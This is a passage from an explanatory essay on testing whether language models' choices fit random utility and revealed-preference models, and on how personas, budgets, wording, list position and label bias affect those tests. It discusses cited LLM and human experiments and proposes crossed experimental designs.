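The larger budget changes the consequences, so the square-root choosers from the earlier lamp example produce both shares without any change in tastes. The user's possessions also change the consequences. If the user already has a lamp, answer A leads to two lamps, and the second may be worth less than the first.

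The student persona doesn't change the consequences, but it does change the tastes the agent should serve. No single distribution over rankings can produce both a 50% and a 20% chance of choosing the lamp from the same two options. Still, few people would call an agent inconsistent for buying less on behalf of a thrifty student. We should treat each persona as a separate chooser with its own distribution over rankings, and test it on its own set of menus. We should do the same for instructions about values, such as "put the environment first".

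Swapping the order and labels gives the agent no reason to choose differently. The lamp's share should stay at 50%, so the rise to 62% violates invariance. Paraphrasing the prompt should not change the share either.

The student persona and the swapped labels look alike in the data, because both change the share of answers choosing each option while leaving the options the same. Researchers can tell them apart only by judging the prompt itself, and they should do this before they see the answers. Some cases are hard to judge. Telling the agent that the user owns a second lamp changes what the user ends up with, but calling one of two outcomes "the status quo" doesn't, unless switching itself takes money, time or effort. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found that, on average, models were less likely to choose an allocation the further it was from the one labelled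 as the status quo.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends a similar division for consistency tests. Prices and income vary within a batch of questions, while the model keeps one role throughout. The batch also includes several descriptions of the same formal problem, so any inconsistency between them counts as a violation.

### What income has that a persona lacks

Income is measured in dollars, so we can raise it by one dollar. It affects every option through the money left after the purchase, and having more income is never worse. Each condition on prices and income in the lamp example relied on at least one of these facts.

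None of them holds for a persona. No scale measures how far a student is from a business traveller. Switching from one to the other can raise the value of some options and lower the value of others by any amount. Since neither persona is "more" than the other, we also can't say which way the lamp's share has to move.

Slutsky symmetry therefore has no counterpart for personas. Cutting the rug's price by a cent leaves the user an extra cent only if the agent buys the rug, but nobody can make the user slightly more of a student only if the agent buys it. Bhattacharya's weaker condition has no counterpart for the same reason.

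The income analogy works for some quantities other than money. For example, a travel agent's user might have six free hours, and each trip would use some of them. The hours left then replace the money left, as long as the user would never prefer fewer hours.

Stakes are a less direct match, because multiplying every prize in a set of gambles by ten adds more to the large prizes than to the small ones. To predict the effect, we need to know how utility depends on the size of the prize. If the utility of a prize is its square root, for example, every expected utility is multiplied by about 3.2 and the ranking of the gambles stays the same.

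Even a stated budget may not behave like income. An agent that reads "the budget is $400" may infer that the user wants an expensive lamp, which is a change in tastes. If the user loses any unspent money, a larger budget should matter only when it makes more options affordable.

### Redescribing the options too freely

Describing options as goods plus money left removed a false violation in the lamp example, but redescribing options can also remove real violations. Suppose we count "a lamp listed first" and "a lamp listed second" as different options, and do the same for buying nothing. The two versions of the prompt then have no option in common, so a RUM fits the shares of 50% and 62%.

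If we rename the options in the altered three-option example "a from a list of two", "a from a list of three" and so on, the violation disappears. Renaming options this way makes any choice frequencies fit some random utility model (RUM), because no option then appears in more than one menu.

It is sensible to redescribe an option only when the context changes something the user could reasonably care about having, such as money or a second lamp. The new descriptions should also be comparable across contexts. With money, we can still assume that a lamp with $364 ranks above a lamp with $64. We can't assume any such ranking across personas, so if we included the persona in each option's description, an experiment with 50 personas and one menu for each could never count against random utility.

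### Budget-allocation tests

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of how consistently a language model spends a budget. They had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at varying prices, in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. They checked whether a single utility function could explain its decisions.

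Such a function exists exactly when the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Choosing one combination of goods when another was affordable reveals that the first is at least as good, and strictly better if the second cost less. GARP forbids any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. The consumer of food and services described earlier violates GARP.

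The usual measure of how badly choices break GARP is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the highest fraction of the budget at which the cycles disappear, when we count only comparisons where the rejected combination cost no more than that fraction. The food and services consumer spent $12 each time while the other combination cost $9, so the index is 9/12, or 0.75. A fully consistent chooser scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in every task, which was better than the human subjects.

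GARP is stricter than a RUM because it requires one utility function for a whole run of answers. If 100 runs on the same budgets all satisfy GARP, the pooled choices also fit a RUM, since we can give each run's utility function a weight of 1%. The reverse isn't true, because a model that draws a new utility function for every answer fits a RUM but will often break GARP within a run.

A model can also score 1 without choosing carefully. If it always spends half its points on each of the two goods, whatever the prices, its choices satisfy GARP because it acts as if it were maximising the product of the two quantities.

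Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of the tasks with four newer models. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. In the social task, it divided them between itself and another agent. Each run had 25 rounds with different exchange rates, and each model completed 100 runs per task. The average CCEI scores were:

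| Model | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.980 | 0.994 |

Averages in comparable human experiments range from about 0.86 to 0.98. But the models could see their earlier answers in each run, which may have helped them stay consistent. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in a single reply, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek didn't.

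These tests always gave the model a budget of 100 points but varied what the points could buy. Doubling both exchange rates gives the model the same options as doubling its points at the old rates. The tests therefore include changes in real income, but mix them with changes in relative prices, so the scores don't isolate an income effect.

### Do personas make models less consistent?

Wang and colleagues also assigned the models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. Across four models and two tasks, none of the 112 comparisons with the plain prompt showed a significant change in CCEI. The experiment had enough runs to detect a difference of about 0.01. In other tasks, such as sharing money or contributing to a common fund, personas did change what the models chose. We'd expect this pattern if each persona has its own stable preferences.

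Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent, and had it spend 100 points on two products at varying prices. The basic agent's average CCEI was 0.916 in one set of runs and 0.850 in another, while the economist's was 0.298 and the biotechnology expert's was 0.127.

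The counts of GARP violations are much closer. In 100 runs each, the basic agents had 99 and 70, the economist had 100 and the biotechnology expert had 88. So nearly all of the apparent effect is in how severe the violations were, and the severity figures look wrong. At least 12 of the biotechnology expert's runs had no violation and must have scored 1. Those runs account for 0.12 of the 0.127 average, so the other 88 averaged less than 0.01. If the agent spent its whole budget, a score that low would require some price to change by a factor of more than 100 between rounds.

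Wen also lists an average score of 0.873 for the earlier GPT study but only three violations in 100 runs. These figures conflict, because if at least 97 runs scored 1, the average can't be below 0.97. Unspent budgets or errors in recording the answers could explain the biotechnology expert persona's scores better than cyclic preferences do. The null result from Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence, although they tested different models and personas.

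### Wording in budget tests

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's consistency scores held up under different demographic descriptions and levels of randomness, but were sensitive to the wording used to frame the choice.

*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* describes two reframings. One stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". This changes only the framing, because the model could still buy exactly the same combinations. The other replaced the continuous budget with a list of 11 options. This also removes options, so a model whose favourite split isn't on the list has to pick another.

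Wang and colleagues made a similar change, using a list of 21 options, and Llama and Qwen became less consistent. The list format also significantly changed all four models' answers in about half of the other games. A standard GARP check can exaggerate this kind of drop because it counts every other affordable split as rejected, including those missing from the list.

### Can the prompt itself be a budget?

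A budget limits what the chooser can have, so we could treat any restriction in the prompt as a budget. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, did this with moral questions. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 further rounds, the model chose a complete set of five ratings from a restricted list, which Seror built to mirror a budget constraint.

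Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of 1,000 simulated random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level. Some models therefore showed real structure in their choices, but most didn't clearly beat random choice.

The analogy with income works here because the statements stayed the same and only the available answers changed. It fails if we count every change of context as a new budget. A persona or a paraphrase leaves the same answers available, so there are no different budgets to compare under GARP.

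Other objections apply to budget tests in general. Andrews notes that Tan and colleagues dispute whether rational choice is a suitable foundation for language models' behaviour, and that the economist Federico Echenique has questioned common interpretations of the CCEI. The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected combination cost exactly the full budget. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this when the model always spends its full budget.

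### Personas and wording in forced choices

Studies of context often average together changes that have quite different meanings. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them forced choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a principle shifted by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

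Some scenarios changed the consequences, such as whether a swerving car would hit one person or two. Others changed the role, from a man choosing a partner to a woman choosing one. A model with perfectly stable preferences could choose differently in both cases, so the averages don't measure inconsistency.

One persona in the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues changed both the budget and the stated preference for comfort. The prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. With this persona, the estimated value of access to the hotel club rose from HK$1,349 to HK$12,730 for GPT-4o, and from HK$849 to HK$92,562 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200.

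These estimates divide the effect of club access on the choice by the effect of price, so they become very large when price has little effect. Price shouldn't matter much to a traveller whose company is paying, because every room leaves the traveller with the same amount of money. The persona therefore changes both the consequences of the choice, by having the company pay, and the traveller's tastes, by asking for comfort. A researcher could separate the two effects by testing one prompt in which the company pays but nobody mentions comfort, and another in which the traveller wants comfort but pays the bill.

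A budget-minded student persona had the opposite effect. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of pairs.

Changing the wording also changed some estimates. Reusens and colleagues added a description of famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view. The view's estimated value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The longer text promises a better view, so this isn't a clean failure of invariance. Converting the prices from Hong Kong to US dollars is a cleaner test, and most of the estimates stayed similar. Paraphrasing the prompt had little effect on Gemini but moved some of Llama's estimates from positive to negative.

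Images can also act as frames. Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, found that a model made riskier financial choices after seeing images with positive emotional content, even when it could update its beliefs about the odds correctly.

Fitted preferences can misrepresent how much a frame matters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* repeated its portfolio questions in three wordings. The estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 (8B) was 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058, while that of Gemma 4 (31B) stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama's preferences seem to depend on the wording far more than Gemma's.

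The fitted choice probabilities suggest that wording changes the two models' choices by similar amounts. One example is a choice between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. With position bias removed, the formulas imply that Llama picks the safer one 52%, 47% and 49% of the time in the three wordings, and that Gemma picks it 5%, 9% and 10% of the time, a range of about five percentage points for each model. Llama is close to indifferent in every wording, so a small shift in its choices produces a large change in its estimated risk aversion. Gemma's estimated risk aversion barely changes across wordings, but the strength of its preferences does change.

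## Is the test still valid when the context changes between menus?

The test is valid if every menu appears in the same mix of contexts. If the mix differs between menus, the test can reject a language model whose preferences are stable within each context. Even with the same mix, a pass shows only that choices averaged over contexts fit a random utility model, which can happen even when choices differ greatly from one context to another. List order needs separate treatment, because shuffling doesn't give menus of different lengths the same mix of orders.

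### When the mix differs between menus

Suppose a model always ranks the options abc with one system prompt (the instructions that come before the question) and bac with another. A researcher uses the second prompt to collect most of the answers for {a, b} but few of those for {a, b, c}, then switches to the first prompt for the rest.

| Menu | Answers with prompt 1 (abc) | Answers with prompt 2 (bac) | a's share |
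|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 20% | 80% | 0.2 |
| {a, b, c} | 80% | 20% | 0.8 |

The Block–Marschak polynomial for a in {a, b} is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so no RUM fits. Yet the language model has one fixed ranking with each prompt. The lamp example was an extreme case of this problem, with one menu offered only at the low income and the other only at the high income.

Much smaller imbalances can also make the test reject. In this example, a's share always equals the first prompt's share of the answers. If that prompt supplies 48% of the answers for {a, b} and 52% for {a, b, c}, a's share rises by four percentage points. With 2,000 answers per menu, a test of this inequality at the 5% level would reject about 81% of the time.

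Drawing the prompt at random for every query solves the problem. The mix of prompts will still differ slightly between menus by chance, but the bootstrap allows for this because the choice of prompt is another source of randomness in each answer. Drawing one prompt for each menu and using it for all 2,000 answers doesn't work, because one menu may then get only the first prompt and another only the second.

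### When preferences affect the menu

An imbalance is harder to correct if nobody recorded the context. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery platform. Half its customers prefer a sushi restaurant, a, and half prefer a pizzeria, b. A more expensive sushi restaurant, c, has just joined, and nobody orders from it. The platform guesses who might like c and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

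Restaurant a then gets 10% of the orders from {a, b} and 90% of the orders from {a, b, c}. This is because the longer menu went to people who already preferred sushi. Adding c hasn't changed anyone's choice, even though it looks like a decoy that draws people to a.

Wang proves that any choice data can arise from random utility if menus may depend on preferences. For each choice in the data, Wang invents a customer who ranks the chosen option first and assumes that the platform showed this customer that menu. These customers are all rational, and together they reproduce the data exactly. Violations of regularity or the Block–Marschak inequalities therefore count against random utility only if we know that menus didn't depend on preferences. Researchers usually assume this without saying so, and Wang calls the assumption a "hidden RCT" (randomised controlled trial).

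If we assume that the customers are rational, we can still use the data to estimate what share would choose a if everyone saw the same menu. In the example, each menu goes to half of all customers. Everyone who ordered a must prefer a to b, and everyone who ordered b must prefer b to a. The two groups are the same size, so a would get exactly 50% if everyone saw {a, b}. If everyone saw {a, b, c}, a would get between 45% and 50%, because the 5% of all customers who chose a from {a, b} might prefer c. But we can't use these bounds to test random utility, because we assumed it to derive them.

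In most experiments on language models, the researcher chooses the menus in advance, so the model's preferences can't affect them. In the logs of a working shopping agent, however, the user's request affects both the menu and the preferences. A request for a cheap running watch changes which products appear on the page and which ones the agent should prefer. Menus and preferences are also linked if the agent draws up its own shortlist, or if a researcher picks each new menu in response to earlier answers that the model can still see.

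### When equal mixing hides a reversal

Suppose the researcher instead collects half of the answers for each menu with each system prompt. The model still ranks abc with one prompt and bac with the other, so a gets half the choices from {a, b} and half from {a, b, c}. The data pass the test, since a RUM that draws each ranking half the time fits these shares exactly. But changing the prompt reverses the model's preference between a and b, and this reversal is not visible in the pooled shares.

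The model passes because the set of RUMs is convex, which means a weighted average of two RUMs is another RUM if the weights are the same for every menu, as with pooled choosers. With the 80/20 split, the weights changed between menus, so no single average described the choices from both.

Models narrower than a RUM can fail on pooled choices even when they hold in each context. Suppose choices follow a logit in each of two contexts. In the first, the odds of a to b are 4:1, and c takes half the choices when it is available. In the second, the odds are 1:4 and c takes almost nothing. If each menu is shown equally often in both contexts, a and b split {a, b} evenly, but they get about 30% and 45% of the choices from {a, b, c}. Adding c moves the odds from 1:1 to about 2:3, so the pooled choices still fit a RUM but violate IIA, even though the choices within each context satisfy it.

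*Is Complexity the Problem?* gives an example in which the pooled choices of two choosers break regularity, but pooling didn't create the violation, because neither chooser fits a RUM. Each satisfies "simple scalability", in which every option has a fixed score and a higher score makes it more likely to be chosen. Adding z to the menu {x, y} raises x's share from 0.2 to 0.3 for one chooser and from 0.7 to 0.8 for the other, which a RUM doesn't allow. The pooled share therefore rises too, from 0.45 to 0.55.

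### Position bias survives random order

Researchers often shuffle the options to deal with position bias. *Stance Drift* (2026), for example, shuffles answer choices because trying every order is impractical. Shuffling gives every option in a menu the same chance of each position, but it doesn't make menus of different lengths comparable.

Suppose a model values a at 1, b at 0 and c at −10. It adds a bonus of 2 to whichever option comes first, then picks the option with the highest total.

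| First in the list | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| a | a (3 against 0) | a (3 against 0) |
| b | b (2 against 1) | b (2 against 1) |
| c | – | a (1 against 0) |
| a's share in random order | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The model never picks c, but c comes first in a third of the longer lists. Neither a nor b then gets the bonus for coming first, so the model's real preference for a decides the choice. The polynomial for a in {a, b} is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, so no RUM fits the shuffled choices.

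The test correctly rejects a RUM, because these choice frequencies don't fit one. But it would be wrong to conclude that adding c changed the language model's utility for a or b.

The effect grows as the menu gets longer. If the other options are all as bad as c, the model picks b only when b comes first, so a's share of a menu with n options is 1 − 1/n. That is 80% with five options and 94% with 18. Random noise weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the totals in the table were logit scores at temperature 1, a's share would still rise from 61.1% to 65.1%.

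The contexts differ between the menus, because c can't come first in a list that doesn't include it. So collecting more answers doesn't help, and neither does averaging over every possible order, which gives exactly 1/2 and 2/3.

Only some position biases can cause a false alarm. If the model names the first option in a fixed share of its answers, shuffling the options turns those answers into uniform choice. This can hide a violation, as in the earlier example, but can't create one. A position bonus can create one because its effect depends on which other options are on the menu.

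*Attention Overload* (2021) credits Rubinstein and Salant (2006) with an early theory of random choice from randomly ordered lists, so the problem isn't specific to language models. But these models often have strong position or label biases. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 picked one slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the researchers could remove the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

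Even a weaker position bias can matter. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible answers, each associated with a different cultural region. The order was balanced, so without position bias, each region's answer would have been first in about 10% of the cases where it was chosen. For the Confucian Asia answers, the figure was 15.6%, and first place was also over-represented for eight other regions. *CCD-Bench* calls the bias negligible, which is reasonable for comparing the ten answers with each other, since every list had all ten. But the bias may not be negligible when comparing lists of two with lists of ten.

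### What this means for shuffled experiments

The watch experiment shuffled its list for every query, so a position bonus could explain some or all of its rejections. Its distances would then be hard to interpret, because they would combine position bias with any real effect of the menu on the model's preferences.

If Chang and colleagues saved the order of each list, they could check this without new queries. They could choose one watch and use only the answers from lists where it came first. The bonus then always goes to the same watch, so it can't cause a violation. In the example with a, b and c, the model would pick a from {a, c}, b from {b, c} and a from {a, b, c} whenever c came first. The ranking abc explains all three choices.

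A researcher could repeat the check for each of the 18 watches, holding that watch in first place. Each test would have about 220 answers per menu of nine watches instead of 2,000, and would account only for a bonus for first place. If second place also has a bonus, the researcher has to hold the first two watches fixed.

New experiments can avoid the problem by keeping the list the same length. To offer {a, b}, the researcher would still list c but mark it as sold out. Then c comes first in a third of the lists whether or not it is available, and a gets 2/3 of the choices from both menus. However, a sold-out option may still influence the choice, perhaps as a decoy. Replacing c with an empty line avoids this, but the method works only if the first real option doesn't get the bonus when the empty line comes first.

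Labels are easier to deal with. According to *GYROval*, Zheng and colleagues found that models' preference for particular labels was a bigger problem than their preference for particular positions, and another study found a bias towards "A" across 43 models even when the options were in random order. Shuffling the options can't remove this bias if the first option always gets the label "A".

Instead, the researcher can give each option a different random letter from the whole alphabet. Suppose the bonus of 2 goes to the letter A instead of to first place. Then b has the letter A one time in 26, and a wins the other 25 times, both before and after c joins the menu.

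Random assignment keeps the test valid if we could do it before choosing the menu. For example, we can randomly assign letters to all 18 watches and then offer any selection of them. The watches' values, including any bonus from their letters, then have the same distribution in every menu, as a RUM requires. We can't assign list positions this way, because which watch comes first depends on which watches are on the list. Assigning letters in advance also fails if the model favours whichever letter on the menu comes earliest in the alphabet.

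### A valid design

For other context variables, such as system prompts, personas and wordings, we can cross every menu with every context. Four options make 11 menus of two or more, so five contexts would require 55 combinations, or 110,000 answers at 2,000 each. That is far fewer than each model gave in the watch experiment. The analysis then has three steps:

1. Test whether a RUM fits the choices within each context.
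2. Compare the shares for the same menu across contexts. With many menus, some differences will appear by chance, so this needs a joint test instead of a separate one for each menu.
3. Pool the answers, giving each context the same weight in every menu, and test whether a RUM fits the average.

The table shows what each combination of results would mean if we knew the choice probabilities exactly.

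| Within contexts | Same menu across contexts | Pooled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A RUM fits in all | Same shares | Fits | One stable distribution can explain all the choices |
| A RUM fits in all | Different shares | Fits | Choices are stable within each context, but the context affects them |
| A RUM fails in all | Same shares | Fails | The menu causes violations, and the context makes no difference |
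| A RUM fails in some or all | Different shares | Fails | At least one context has a violation that survives averaging |
| A RUM fails in some or all | Different shares | Fits | Averaging hides the violations |
| A RUM fits in all | Same or different | Fails | Impossible if every menu has the same mix of contexts |

The last row is a useful check on the experiment because seeing that result in real data suggests that the mix differed between menus, or that the separate tests had too few answers to detect a violation.

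If the choice shares differ between contexts, the interpretation depends on what changed. Shares can differ between personas without this being a fault, but if they differ between two labellings of the same options, the language model violates invariance, even if a random utility model fits its choices under each labelling.

Andrews advises keeping one role throughout a batch of questions, which fits this design because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The setting can change between batches, for example from buying groceries to saving for retirement. To test a RUM, each batch also needs the full set of menus. If one role answers only the pairs and another only the larger menus, we can't tell an effect of the role from an effect of the menu.

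### A crossed experiment with people

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) used a crossed design with people. They recruited 2,135 people online to choose between lotteries. The menus covered every possible selection from five lotteries, plus a default that always paid 12 tokens. The context was the effort needed to understand the lotteries. At low effort, people saw each prize as a plain number. At medium and high effort, they had to work it out by adding and subtracting three or five numbers.

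Everyone faced the same menu at all three costs, with the same prizes and probabilities, so a fully attentive person would have no reason to choose differently. The table gives the p-value for a RUM at each cost and an estimate of how many people considered all five lotteries when all five were on the menu.

| Cost of attention | p-value for a RUM | Considered all five lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | 91% |
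| Medium | 0.09 | 62% |
| High | 0.90 | 21% |

At the 5% significance level, the test doesn't reject a random utility model at any one of the three arithmetic difficulties. But it strongly rejects the hypothesis that one distribution over rankings explains the choices at all three (p < 0.002). A researcher who had tested only one difficulty could have concluded that people's choices came from a stable random utility, without learning that the distribution changed when the arithmetic got harder.

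The test also rejects a RUM on the pooled data (p = 0.0037), which should be impossible if each separate dataset fits a RUM. The separate tests most likely missed a real violation, probably at medium cost, because each used only 4,099 choices, compared with 12,297 in the pooled test.

The pooled p-value may be too low. Aguiar and colleagues treat the 12,297 choices as independent, although each person answered the same menu three times. People who like a lottery at one cost will probably like it at the others, so the pooled data contain less information than 12,297 independent choices would. This matters less for differences between costs, because comparing people with themselves usually makes differences easier to measure. But the cost always fell from high to medium to low, so some of those differences could come from practice.

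A model called logit attention explained the results better. In this model, people first notice some of the lotteries, then choose the best of those. Each set of lotteries has a fixed weight, and the chance of noticing exactly that set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets the menu allows. The data were consistent with preferences that stayed the same at every cost while attention changed (p = 0.66). The version published as *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023) also rejects a RUM but not logit attention. A context can therefore change choices without changing what people want, and a longer or more complicated prompt might do the same to a language model.

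List order may also have affected choices. The default always came first, and the lotteries followed in random order. People chose a lottery more often when it came right after the default, especially at high cost. Aguiar and colleagues left this effect for future work. Randomizing the order wouldn't necessarily have prevented the effect from causing violations, because the menus had different lengths.

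### Frames that make an option more attractive

We can include the effect of a frame in the model instead of removing it. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) consider a page that always shows the same products but marks some of them, for example as bestsellers or editor's picks. An unmarked product x has utility u(x), and a marked one has u(x) + v(x), where v(x) can't be negative. Both u and v vary between choosers, but their distribution doesn't depend on which products are marked.

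This rules out some patterns even for a chooser with fixed utilities. Suppose the chooser picks z when nothing has a mark, but x when only y has one. Neither x nor z has a mark in either case, so the first choice implies that z is better than x, and the second implies the opposite. With just two products, there are four ways to place the marks and 16 possible patterns of choice, but only six fit the model.

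When choosers differ, the ordinary Block–Marschak polynomials apply to the shares of marked products, with the set of marked products in place of the menu. This works because marking a rival gives a marked product stronger competition, as adding that rival to a menu would. Choosers can also pick unmarked products, but the polynomials don't restrict those shares, so Cheung and Masatlioglu add further conditions for them.

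Their example shows why the extra conditions are necessary. Product a never has a mark, and its share depends on which of its rivals do:

| Marked products | a's share |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| b only | 45% |
| c only | 45% |
| b and c | 10% |

It makes sense that a loses customers whenever a rival gets a mark, but the losses from marking each rival alone limit the loss from marking both. Marking b alone draws 25% of all customers away from a, and so does marking c alone. Anyone who would stay with a in both cases would also stay when both rivals are marked, because a is still better than each of them. So marking both can draw away at most 50%, which would leave a with at least 20%.

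The corresponding polynomial is 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10, which is negative, so no distribution of u and v fits.

We can treat first place in a list as a mark. The model that gave a bonus of 2 to the first option then fits this theory exactly, although its shuffled choices across menus fit no RUM. A researcher could check whether such a bonus explains a language model's choices by keeping the menu fixed and changing only which option comes first. Suppose the model always picks b when a is first, and c when b is first. Picking b implies that b is better than c without any bonus, and picking c implies that c is better than b even when b has one, so no bonus for first place can explain both choices.

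The theory covers only frames that attach to particular options and never make them less attractive. A "Sponsored" tag might put some buyers off, in which case v would be negative. A persona or a rewording of the whole prompt doesn't attach to any particular option, and a larger budget can change the value of every option at once. The theory also keeps the menu fixed, so it can't be used to test whether adding an option changes how the model chooses between the others. Testing this still requires changing the menu within each context.
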